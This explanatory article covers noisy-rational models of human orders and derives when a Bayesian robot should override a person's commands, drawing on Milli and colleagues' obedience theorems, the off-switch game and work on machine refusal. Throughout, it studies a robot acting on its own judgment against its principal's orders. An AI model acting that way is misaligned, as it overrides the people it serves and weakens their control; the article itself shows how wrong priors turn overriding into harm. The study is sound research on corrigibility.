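# Modeling human orders as noisy-rational choices of a preferred robot action

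## The model of an order as a noisy choice

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers people's preferences from their behaviour instead of relying on a programmer to specify the goal. When a person gives a robot an order, the robot can carry it out as given, or it can treat the order as evidence about her preferences and take the action they favour. The two designs usually lead to the same action, but they can differ when a person orders something that is bad for her. To handle such cases, the robot needs a model of how people come to give such orders. In the standard model, an order is a noisy choice. The person tends to order the action that is best for her, and the worse a mistake would be for her, the less often she makes it.

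Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use the example of a self-driving car. The car should hand control to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The car receives much the same order in both cases, so the right response also depends on how well each person's orders reflect their own interests, and on what the car already has reason to believe about those interests (the child presumably doesn't want to crash).

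### From an order to a belief

An order $o$ is an action that the human tells the robot to take in the current state $s$ of the world. The robot may execute it or do something else. The reward parameters θ are a list of numbers that encode what the human values. For the car, they might be the weights on speed, comfort and the risk of a crash. The human knows θ, but the robot does not. The action value $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward expected under θ if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

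The robot starts with a prior $P(\theta)$, its beliefs about her values before she has ordered anything. To learn from an order it also needs a likelihood, the probability that she would give this order if θ were the truth. The noisy-choice model supplies one:

$$P(o \mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,o;\theta))}{\sum_a \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a;\theta))}$$

The sum runs over all the actions she could have ordered. A person who orders this way is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, and β is her rationality coefficient. Bayes' rule then turns prior and likelihood into a posterior, the robot's beliefs once it has taken the order into account:

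$$P(\theta \mid s,o)\propto P(o \mid s,\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Suppose the robot has three actions available, worth 2, 1 and 0 to the human. The probability that she orders each of them depends on β as follows.

| Value of the action | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.002 |

At β = 0 the human chooses an order uniformly at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that she orders the best action approaches 1. For β in between, the odds of one order against another are $\exp(\beta\,\Delta Q)$, where $\Delta Q$ is the difference in value. An action that is better by one unit is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be ordered at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. Since the odds depend only on differences in value, adding the same constant to every value doesn't change them.

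A robot can use an order to update its beliefs about θ. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0 under the first hypothesis, and 0, 1 and 2 under the second. If the human orders the first action and β = 1, the order is 7.4 times as likely under the first hypothesis, whose probability rises to 0.88. At β = 3, the order is about 400 times as likely and the probability exceeds 0.99. At β = 0, the robot learns nothing from the order. An order for the middle action is uninformative at any β because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. Whether the robot should obey an order depends on the prior as well as on β.

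### Where the exponential comes from

The noisy-choice formula builds on work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959, as an axiom, that how often a person picks one option relative to another does not depend on the other options available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each option has a positive desirability, and that a person picks it with probability equal to its share of the total desirability. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on models of human behaviour for robotics, obtains the noisy-choice formula from this rule by making desirability an exponential function of reward.

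That leaves open why desirability should be exponential and not, say, quadratic. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from a slightly stronger version of the axiom, in which the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the gap $d$ in value between the two options, through some function $\psi(d)$. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third equals the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, so $\psi(d_1+d_2)=\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$. If better options must also be likelier, $\psi$ must be exponential, $\psi(d)=\exp(\beta d)$. This argument needs the third option. When a person has only two, such as stopping a robot or letting it continue, the axiom permits other increasing functions of the gap, and the exponential is a convention.

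A second way to derive the formula starts from errors of judgement. Suppose the human misjudges the value of each action by a random amount and orders the one that looks best to her. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with its long tail on the high side) with scale 1/β, her orders follow the formula exactly. The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28/β. In the example above, this is more than the gap between neighbouring actions when β = 1 and less than half the gap when β = 3. Pitis cites Yellott's 1977 proof that, for three or more options and independent errors from the same distribution, Luce's axiom holds only if the errors are Gumbel.

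Robotics took the formula mainly from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of an expert's action proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the action's value if later behaviour is optimal and α expresses confidence in the expert. They justified this distribution only by saying that it fits their assumptions about the expert and is easy to reason with. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, arrives at the same family of distributions by choosing, among all distributions that agree with what is known, the one that adds the least information.

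*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies that principle to a person who settles for good enough. If we assume only that her choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, the maximum-entropy distribution with that shortfall is the Boltzmann distribution, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For the three actions above, β = 0 gives an average loss of 1 unit, β = 1 gives 0.42 and β = 3 gives 0.05. This is perhaps the most usable interpretation of β, because one could hope to measure an average loss.

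Pitis regards the agreement of so many derivations as a sign that the form matters, but it is weak evidence about people. The derivations start from consistency requirements, an assumed distribution of errors or a choice to assume as little as possible, not from data on people giving orders. Pitis's own axioms prescribe how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists much the same justifications and grants that the model is useful, but still calls for richer models.

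### Two conventions for β

Some papers multiply by the rationality coefficient β, and others divide by it. Ramachandran and Amir multiply, as do Jeon and colleagues. Milli and colleagues divide. In their model, the human gives an order with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, so zero means perfect rationality and infinity means pure chance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which concerns a robot that a person may switch off, also divides. From here on, β is always a multiplier, and values from papers that divide appear as their reciprocals.

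Whether β is a divisor or a multiplier is easy to miss, but it has a large effect. Milli and colleagues run their simulations at β = 2 unless they note otherwise, which is equivalent to a multiplier of 0.5. In the three-action example, a person with a multiplier of 0.5 orders the best action 51% of the time. A reader who mistook the 2 for a multiplier would expect 87%.

A value of β is meaningful only once the units of reward are fixed. If all rewards double and β halves, every order keeps its probability, so, as Pitis points out, we can infer only their product from choices. Milli and colleagues fix the scale by drawing ten reward parameters, and ten features for each action, from a standard normal distribution. With ten actions, the best then typically beats the second best by about 1.7 units, and a person with a β of 0.5 orders it over the second best with odds of a little over two to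 one. She is a fairly unreliable supervisor, though more reliable than a person with the same β in the three-action example.

### What the model assumes about an order

The formula's denominator assumes that the human chooses from exactly the actions the robot could take. If she has never heard of one of the car's driving modes, her failure to order it reveals nothing about her values, but the formula counts it as a rejection. The formula also treats the options as distinct, so listing one action twice under two names changes the predicted orders.

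She also has to value the actions correctly apart from the noise. $Q$ is an action's true long-run value given her real preferences, which means that she foresees what each action leads to. In the model, she can slip, more often when little is at stake, but she can't be wrong in a consistent direction. The model fits a child who presses the manual-driving button by accident tolerably well, but it doesn't fit one who believes that the button turns on the radio, because she will make the same mistake every time she wants music.

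Finally, she names a single action and means it literally. Her order depends only on the current state and θ, so she doesn't exaggerate after the robot ignores her or choose an order to teach it something. Milli and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human acts without awareness of the robot. Real people sometimes violate each of these assumptions, and some violations matter more than others.

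### Orders among other kinds of feedback

An order is one of many human acts that a robot can read in this way. Jeon and colleagues define a reward-rational choice by two ingredients. One is the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options from which the person chose, whether or not anyone showed them to her. The other is a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour that has a reward. The probability of her choice $c$ is then

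$$P(c \mid r,\mathcal{C})\propto \exp\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward function and ξ a trajectory, a whole course of robot behaviour. They also allow a variant in which choices map to single actions and $Q$ takes the place of $r$. An order is the plainest case of that variant.

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
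|---|---|---|
| Order | The robot's available actions | The action itself |
| Comparison | Two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Switching off | Press the switch, or leave it | The robot staying where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction in words | All instructions within the domain | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |

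The last row shows why orders are comparatively simple. A robot that took "Do not go into the water" at face value might just stand still, which is consistent with the instruction. Jeon and colleagues' model rules this out through the option set, since the person could have told the robot to stand still if she had wanted that. An order for a specific action doesn't require this inference. It also carries more information than a press of the off switch, because it picks one action out of perhaps ten, while the switch distinguishes two cases at most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes emergency stops as too sparse a signal to learn a reward from without other feedback.

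Because all these acts are modeled the same way, a robot can combine them. If they are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, each with its own β. It can therefore treat a person as reliable with a switch and unreliable with words. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes language models on people's comparisons between outputs, uses the same model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that this model is still the standard assumption in RLHF, usually with one fixed β for all the data.

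### The supervision game and three robots

The robot uses the likelihood to update its beliefs about the reward parameters θ. To study how it should act on those beliefs, Milli and colleagues embed the model in a game, the supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of sequential decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, here θ. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot then chooses which action to execute. The robot sees the state of the world and the order. Both parties have the same reward, $\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, which is a sum of features φ of the state and action, weighted by θ.

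For most of their analysis they simplify this to a repeated game in which each new state is independent of the previous state and of anything the robot did. An action then has no later consequences, so $Q$ is just the immediate reward $\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. The robot has no reason to try an action just to learn from it, since the next order will come and be equally informative whatever it does now. The simplification also makes the two traditions of inverse reinforcement learning agree, because they differ in how they treat later behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir compute $Q$ as if all later behaviour were optimal, while the maximum-entropy version replaces the best next action with a soft average over all of them.

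The simplified model keeps only the part that bears on obedience. The human knows θ and may err, and the robot shares her objective but can learn about it only from her orders. Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the probability that the robot executes the order it has just received, and compare robots that differ in how they use the history $h$ of states and orders so far.

The blindly obedient robot executes the latest order regardless of its own beliefs. It needs no prior, likelihood or β, and its performance is exactly that of the actions the human orders.

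The posterior-mean robot averages θ over its posterior and takes the best action for that average, $\arg\max_a \phi(s,a)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid h]$. Because reward is linear in θ, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the expected θ, even when the posterior is spread over very different hypotheses. The posterior-mean robot is therefore the best possible robot in the repeated game, provided that its prior and its model of the human are correct. Ramachandran and Amir had proved a similar result for sequential tasks, showing that for a fixed distribution over reward functions, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also minimises the expected loss.

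The maximum-likelihood robot does not use a prior. It picks the θ that makes the observed orders most probable, $\hat{\theta}=\arg\max_\theta \prod_i P(o_i \mid s_i,\theta)$, and acts as if that θ were true. After one order, its estimate therefore depends only on that order, while the posterior-mean robot's estimate also depends on its prior. Milli and colleagues study it as an approximation because computing a full posterior can take a great deal of computation in complex environments. At β = 1, its estimate is the same as that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

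## How the coefficient decides whether one order is obeyed

The posterior-mean robot obeys an order if the ordered action looks best after the robot has counted the order as evidence. The weight of that evidence depends on β. With only two actions, we can do the calculation by hand.

### A robot that is 90% sure

Suppose the robot can take action A or action B. It is 90% sure that A is better for the human by 2 units of reward, and it gives the other 10% to B being better by 2. (These numbers, and those in the later variations, are invented for illustration and don't come from an experiment.) The human orders B. If B really is better, the noisy-choice model gives her order a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$. If A is better, her order is a mistake and has a probability of $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$. The second probability is $e^{-2\beta}$ times the first, so Bayes' rule turns prior odds of 9 to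 1 on A into

$$\frac{P(A \text{ better}\mid \text{order } B)}{P(B \text{ better}\mid \text{order } B)}=9\,e^{-2\beta}$$

Since the gap is 2 units either way, the robot simply takes the action that is more likely to be the better one.

| β | Chance that she orders the better action | Robot's belief in A after she orders B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.90 | Overrides |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.77 | Overrides |
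| 1 | 88% | 0.55 | Overrides |
| 1.10 | 90% | 0.50 | Indifferent |
| 2 | 98% | 0.14 | Obeys |

The robot switches from overriding an order for B to obeying it where $9e^{-2\beta}=1$, at β = ln(9)/2, or about 1.10. It obeys an order for A at any β, because that order agrees with its prior belief. As β crosses the threshold, the share of her orders that the robot overrides therefore drops from about 18%, which is all her orders for B, to zero.

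The same steps work for any prior $p$ that A is better and any gap $d$ between the actions. The posterior odds on A are $\frac{p}{1-p}e^{-\beta d}$, and they fall to 1 at

$$\beta^{*}=\frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At β\*, the probability that she orders the better action is exactly $p$, as the table shows for 90%. The robot therefore obeys when her order is more likely to be right than its own choice was before she spoke. If the robot is 99% sure of A, the threshold rises to about 2.30. If it has no opinion, the threshold is 0, and it obeys anyone whose orders are even slightly better than chance. So whether the robot obeys a person with a β of 1.5 depends on how sure it already is. It obeys her if it is 90% sure of A and overrides her if it is 99% sure.

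The threshold also depends on the gap between the actions. It halves to 0.55 when the gap is 4 units instead of 2, because the model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Other models of error don't assume this. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a paper on robots that protect people's ability to reach their goals, the robot's model of the human can be either Boltzmann-rational or ε-greedy. An ε-greedy person picks at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise picks the best option. With two actions she errs with probability ε/2, so a robot that is 90% sure obeys her whenever ε is below 0.2, whatever the gap $d$.

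### When the stakes are unequal

Usually the robot would lose more by being wrong in one direction than in the other. Let A be better by $a$ with probability $p$, and B be better by $b$ otherwise. After an order for B, the robot expects A to beat B by $a$ times its new belief in A, minus $b$ times its new belief in B. Each belief is proportional to the prior times the probability of the order, so the robot should override when

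$$p\,a\,P(\text{order }B\mid A\text{ better by }a)\;>\;(1-p)\,b\,P(\text{order }B\mid B\text{ better by }b)$$

Under the noisy-choice model, the two order probabilities are $1/(1+e^{\beta a})$ and $1/(1+e^{-\beta b})$.

In the example of the self-driving car in the snow, A is that the car keeps driving and B is that it hands control to the person who has just tried to take over. The car is 90% sure that A is better by 2 units, but if it is wrong, it may leave the road, and B is better by 10. The threshold for β falls from 1.10 to about 0.13. Someone with a β of 0.13 chooses the better action barely more often than chance when 2 units are at stake, so the car should hand over to almost any adult who knows what the controls do. If the person presses buttons at random, the car should keep driving, because 0.9 × 2 is still more than 0.1 × 10.

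Raising $b$ always favours obedience. Raising $a$ makes a mistake worse but also makes her less likely to make it, and at very high stakes the second effect outweighs the first.

The rule needs the probability of the order, including the denominator of the noisy-choice formula. In the 90% example we could have ignored the denominator because it is the same under both hypotheses. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) proves that leaving it out is harmless in that case and gives an example where it isn't. A robot arm must learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically, and the person shows it an angle. In the paper's reward function, every angle scores higher under the "vertical" hypothesis than under the "horizontal" one. As β grows, a robot that compares only the exponentials therefore concludes that the person wants the cup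 vertical, even when she has just held it horizontally. The denominator corrects for this by comparing the angle she chose with the others she could have chosen under the same hypothesis. A robot that leaves it out could very confidently override a good order.

### Ignoring orders and obeying them strictly

When β = 0, the order probabilities cancel and the rule becomes $p\,a>(1-p)\,b$, so the robot makes the same choice it would have made without an order.

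Some robots behave this way without any model of orders. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) uses a simulation to test when robots should refuse unsafe commands. One of its comparison policies refuses any command whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. The estimate is the true risk plus noise, and the policy doesn't treat the command itself as a sign that the action may be safe, so it would respond the same way to an experienced supervisor and a careless visitor. Another policy blindly obeys every command.

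To see what happens as β grows without bound, it helps to divide the top and bottom of the noisy-choice formula by the term for the ordered action $o$:

$$P(o\mid s,\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{a\neq o}\exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a;\theta)-Q(s,o;\theta)]\big)}$$

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to derive the limit. If some action is better than the ordered one under a given θ, one of the exponentials grows without bound and the robot's belief in that θ goes to zero. If the ordered action is the only best action under θ, all the exponentials go to zero and θ keeps its prior weight. Every θ that keeps any weight therefore ranks the ordered action first, and so does their average. The robot then obeys every undominated order, meaning any order that is the best action under at least one θ it considers possible.

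Real robots only approach this limit. For any finite β, a robot will still override the order if it is sure enough that the human is wrong. With a gap of 2 units and a β of 5, it has to be more than 99.995% sure. Even the limit is not quite blind obedience, because a robot that has ruled out B completely will not take B at any β.

Strict obedience also has a drawback when the human makes a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. If A is actually better in the 90% example, the true reward gives her order for B a probability of 0.27 at β = 0.5, but only 0.018 at β = 2. At β = 2, the robot therefore treats one mistake as near-proof of the wrong values.

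They also state that a robot becomes more confident as β increases, but their argument assumes a uniform prior and doesn't carry over to an order that contradicts the robot's belief. In the 90% example, raising β makes the robot less sure until β reaches the threshold, and then makes it more confident in B.

### Orders that no preference would justify

Raising β does not make the robot obey an order for an action that isn't uniquely best under any θ. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on an estimate of θ never executes such an order. In their example, three actions have the feature values [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. With weights θ₁ and θ₂, the actions are worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. All three tie if the sum is zero, so the middle action is never uniquely best and the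 robot never executes an order to take it.

A passenger's request for a moderate speed has this structure if speed is the only feature in the car's model. She should then want the maximum speed if she likes speed, or the minimum if she dislikes it. But she may have a good reason for her order that the model leaves out, in which case the car is wrong to refuse.

The robot can still learn from an order that it will not follow. If $u$ = θ₁ + θ₂, the human orders the middle action with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta u}+e^{-\beta u})$, which is highest, at one third, when $u$ is zero. At β = 1, she is about seven times as likely to order it if $u$ is 0 as if $u$ is 3. The robot should therefore infer from this order that she doesn't care much either way. The order doesn't show which extreme she prefers, so the robot has to rely on its prior for that.

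The result requires the robot's estimate to be one of the θ it considers possible. This is guaranteed in the three-action example, where θ can be any pair of real numbers. It can fail for a posterior-mean robot that considers only a few candidates, since the average of two candidates need not be a candidate. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1.5 and 0 under one hypothesis and 0, 1.5 and 2 under the other. A robot that finds the two hypotheses equally likely expects the actions to be worth 1, 1.5 and 1, so it obeys an order for the middle one. Both hypotheses imply that the human made a mistake, since the middle action isn't best under either, but it is a good compromise for a robot that doesn't know what she wants.

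### When she repeats the order

Suppose the robot overrides her order for B, the same choice comes up again, and she repeats the order. In Milli and colleagues' model, her orders are independent given θ, so the robot multiplies their likelihoods. Each order for B multiplies the odds on A by $e^{-2\beta}$. At β = 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 3.3 after one order, 1.2 after two and 0.45 after three, so the robot overrides the first two orders and obeys the third.

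In general, the robot obeys once the number of orders exceeds $\frac{1}{\beta d}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A robot that is 99% sure obeys at the fifth order if β is 0.5, and one that is 90% sure obeys at the eleventh if β is 0.1. Only the product of β and the number of orders matters, so three orders from a person with a β of 0.5 have the same effect as one order from a person with a β of 1.5.

Roboticists have built robots that give in to repeated orders without any such calculation. Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* describes an experiment in which people told a robot to knock down a tower it had just built. In one version the robot pleaded with them not to make it do so, but complied if they kept insisting. The noisy-choice model offers a reason for such a rule if the repeated orders are new evidence.

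It is doubtful that repeated orders are independent, which would require the human to make a new judgement each time, with new noise. If she misjudged B once and is sticking to her opinion, the second and third orders only repeat the first, and the robot's belief in A should stay at 0.77 however often she insists. In an intermediate case, she repeats her last order without thinking half the time and chooses afresh the other half. At β = 0.5, a robot that knows this obeys at the fifth order instead of the third.

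People do repeat themselves in this way, at least in the laboratory. Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016), in *Inertia and Decision Making*, had 45 students draw a ball from one of two urns, see whether it won, and then choose an urn for a second draw. The urns were filled so that a Bayesian would stay after a win and switch after a loss. The students chose wrongly 22% of the time when they should have switched, but only 10% of the time when they should have stayed. The difference also appeared when the experimenters had dictated the first choice. Switching was right only after a loss, though, so the loss itself may account for some of the errors. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* cites similar findings from perceptual, free-choice and economic tasks, and suggests that the habit is useful in everyday life, where circumstances usually stay the same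 from moment to moment.

Psychologists disagree about how far repeated choices depart from independence. Michael Birnbaum questioned the assumption that they are independent in an analysis of people's preferences. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that his tests had unknown false-alarm rates and that his results did not replicate within the same participant. But their dispute is about experiments in which nobody overrides the participant's choices. When a robot ignores a person's order, her next order may be partly a response to being ignored.

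There is some evidence that feedback works like this. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog that behaved the same way in the first two episodes and then did something middling in the third. They tended to reward the middling behaviour if the dog had been bad before, and to punish it otherwise.

Studies of physical corrections show how much less accurate a robot can be when it assumes that each correction is independent of the others. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong place, and nine people pushed the arms to correct them. Participants could move only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the right place also squeezed or stretched the bag, which they then had to fix by pushing the other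 arm. A robot that interpreted each push separately inferred from the first one that the person didn't mind about the bag. It picked the right reward out of three candidates 31% of the time, about as often as by chance. A robot that interpreted the pushes as a sequence was right 82% of the time. Hoegerman and Losey also found, with ten users and three tasks, that treating corrections as connected gave more accurate estimates. Both studies are small and tested pushes rather than orders, but people give orders in sequences too.

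Dependence doesn't always make a repeated order weaker evidence. If the first order was a slip of the finger, the override gives her a chance to notice. Suppose she then looks more carefully, so that her β is 2 instead of 0.5. If she still orders B, the robot's belief in A falls from 0.77 to 0.06, and it should obey the second order. A robot that is unsure of β could also take her consistency as a sign that she is more reliable than it had assumed. But she would be just as consistent if she had misunderstood what B does. To weigh a repeated order, the robot would need some idea of why she might have been wrong the first time, which β doesn't provide.

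## What a robot gains by sometimes overriding orders

At a β of 0.5, the robot in the 90% example overrides any first order for B. To find out whether this helps the person it serves, Milli and colleagues compare such a robot with a blindly obedient one. They use two measures. Obedience in round $n$ is the probability that the robot executes the order:

$$\mathcal{O}_n=P(\pi_R(h)=o_n)$$

Here $\pi_R(h)$ is the action the robot takes after the history $h$, which includes the latest order $o_n$. The autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward from the robot's own choice, compared with executing the order:

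$$\Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n,\pi_R(h))-R(s_n,o_n)\big]$$

The expectation averages over the person's possible values, the situations that might arise and the noise in her orders. For the first order in the 90% example, if the better action is worth 2 and the other 0, the measures are as follows.

| β | Reward from her orders | Reward from the robot's choices | Autonomy advantage | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
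| 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.80 | 0.34 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.80 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 | 100% |

The averages combine gains for some people with losses for others. At β = 0.5, the robot takes A whatever a person orders. The nine people in ten who are better off with A gain 0.54 each from this, and the tenth, who is better off with B, loses 1.46.

### What Milli and colleagues prove

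Whenever the robot executes the order, the two rewards in the definition of Δ cancel. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero, and a positive advantage requires some disobedience (Remark 1 in the paper). Disobedience doesn't guarantee an advantage, since a robot that acts at random also disobeys and usually does worse than it would by following the person's orders.

Theorem 1 states that the posterior-mean robot's advantage is never negative. Given the history, the robot picks the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of its options, so the action it picks has at least as high an expected reward. This is true for every history and therefore on average. The advantage is zero in every round only if the robot never finds an action better than the ordered one, which makes it blindly obedient as long as it breaks ties in favour of the order.

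The proof relies on almost nothing specific to orders or robots. Anyone with correct beliefs who is free to ignore a suggestion can expect to do at least as well as someone who must follow it. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the robot's beliefs are.

Theorem 2 describes what happens after many orders. The most the robot could ever gain is the gap between the best action and the one she orders:

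$$\bar{\Delta}_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R_n(\pi_H^*)-R_n(\pi_H)\big]$$

Here $\pi_H^*$ is what a perfectly rational person would order and $\pi_H$ is what this person orders. If the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its advantage converges to this maximum, and its obedience converges to the probability that her order is the best action. Milli and colleagues prove the result for the advantage by considering two cases. If the estimate equals θ, the robot takes the best action and achieves the maximum. If the estimate is wrong, the shortfall is bounded because rewards are bounded, and the probability of this case goes to zero, so the expected shortfall does too.

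The proof as written requires the probability that the estimate exactly equals θ to approach 1, but an average over continuous values will practically never equal θ exactly. This gap is easy to repair, because a robot whose estimate is very close to θ picks a wrong action only when that action is nearly as good as the best one.

The maximum gain from overriding orders is larger for people who give worse orders (Remark 2), because the value of the best action is the same whoever gives the orders, while obeying worse orders yields less.

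Theorem 3 states that the posterior-mean robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. In the limit of very large β, the human is perfectly rational and gives only undominated orders, all of which the robot obeys. Conversely, suppose the robot obeys every order forever. By Theorem 2, its obedience converges to the probability that her order is optimal, so that probability must approach 1. Because the way she chooses orders doesn't change over time, she must have been perfectly rational from the start.

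The theorem applies to the whole series of rounds. In the table, the robot obeys any first order from a person with a β of 2, although she errs 2% of the time. But suppose she orders A and then, when the same choice comes up again, orders B. The two orders cancel, the odds on A return to 9 to 1, and the robot overrides the second order. Any imperfect person whose orders carry some information will eventually be overridden in this way. The theorem omits one exception: if her orders are pure noise and the robot has no initial view of which action is better, it has no reason to disobey and may obey forever.

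A robot's obedience and advantage can both rise as it learns, although Milli and colleagues conclude that the two trade off against each other. Their conclusion holds when the robot is compared with a blindly obedient one. At β = 0.5, the robot in the 90% example initially obeys 68% of orders and has an advantage of 0.34. Once it knows what the person wants, it obeys 73% of her orders and has an advantage of 0.54. Its obedience rises because it started with a strong belief about what she wanted, which was wrong for one person in ten.

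### The simulations

Milli and colleagues simulated the repeated game to see how fast the advantage grows. They used their standard settings of ten actions, ten features and a β of 0.5, with a new θ for each episode. The robot acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it, but Theorem 2 does if the estimate converges.

Over 100 rounds, the robot's advantage is positive and climbs towards the maximum. Obedience starts high, because a maximum-likelihood robot assumes the first order is optimal, and then falls towards the share of orders that are optimal, which is roughly half with these settings. Once the robot has learned the values of a person with a β of 0.5, it would therefore refuse about half of her orders, which few owners would accept even if the results were good.

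A second set of runs compares people with β values of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Milli and colleagues find that the robot's advantage ends up higher with noisier people, but takes longer to reach that level and may be lower early on. They plot these results without giving the values, but we can estimate the maximum advantage from the settings. The best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 units on average. A person with a β of 0.5 orders actions worth a little over 3, which leaves about 1.5 to gain, and a person with a β of 0.1 orders actions worth about 0.9, which leaves about 3.9.

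The robot could help the noisiest people most, but it learns most slowly from them because each order counts for less and they contradict themselves more often. With two actions that differ by 2 units, an average order from a person with a β of 0.5 moves the log-odds towards the truth by 0.46. At β = 0.1 it moves them by only 0.02, so the robot needs about 23 times as many orders to become equally sure. At β = 0, a robot whose prior favors neither action gains nothing.

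These runs illustrate the theorems but don't test them on people. The simulated human follows the noisy-choice formula exactly, and the robot knows which ten features matter to her.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Theorem 1 guarantees that the robot gains on average if people's preferences follow its prior. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that A is better, but A is better for only half of the people it actually serves. At β = 0.5, it takes A whatever the first order is and earns 1.00 on average, while obeying would have earned 1.46. The true advantage of overriding is therefore −0.46, though the robot calculates +0.34 from its prior. Overriding would do at least as well as obeying only if A were better for at least 73% of these people, which is also how often their orders are right. Milli and colleagues warn that the advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret."

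The best reply is that her orders will correct the robot's beliefs if its prior gives the true θ some weight. A person who prefers B and has a β of 0.5 needs about five orders on average to overcome the robot's initial odds of 9 to 1. To limit the damage until then, the robot can obey blindly for a fixed number of rounds, or with a probability that shrinks to zero. Milli and colleagues point out that both methods preserve the maximum advantage in the long run. With either method, the robot loses the early part of the advantage, which depends most on the prior.

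More orders can't lead the robot to the true θ if its prior gives that θ zero probability, for instance because its model leaves out a feature the human cares about. In the simulations, such a robot can do worse than one that always obeys, for as long as it runs.

The robot's model of the human can be wrong too. Suppose the robot assumes a β of 0.5, but the person's β is 2. It overrides all her first orders for B and earns 1.80, when obeying her would have earned 1.96. If it assumes 2 and her β is 0.5, it obeys the first order and misses a gain of 0.34. The second mistake loses more in this example, but it leaves her no worse off than if the robot had always obeyed. Someone whose priority is to do no worse than she would with an obedient robot should therefore prefer to overestimate β at the start.

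Milli and colleagues reply that a maximum-likelihood robot acts the same way whatever β it assumes. That helps only if the person is noisily rational with some β, and they concede that people are not truly noisily rational. If a person consistently misunderstands a control, their orders keep pointing to the wrong values, and the robot grows more confident in those values with every order.

### Reasons to refuse that her reward leaves out

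The supervision game counts only one person's reward. By Theorem 3, the best robot for a perfectly rational fraudster executes every order she gives. If the fraudster sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot corrects them so that the fraud works better.

Most recent work on robots that refuse orders gives other reasons for refusing. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) collects ten cases in which a machine might justifiably not comply. A nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient is showing signs of cardiac arrest. A robot taxi refuses an illegal U-turn, although the passenger points out that the street is empty and has no cameras. An assistant refuses to write phishing emails. What the person wants is not in doubt in any of these cases, so no value of β would lead the machine to refuse on her behalf.

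Legal scholars have proposed that AI agents treat illegality as one such ground. O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that agents should refuse illegal actions even when these serve the people they work for. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, they base this on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law. Without that duty, people could profit by having agents do harm on their behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where its actions would break the law.

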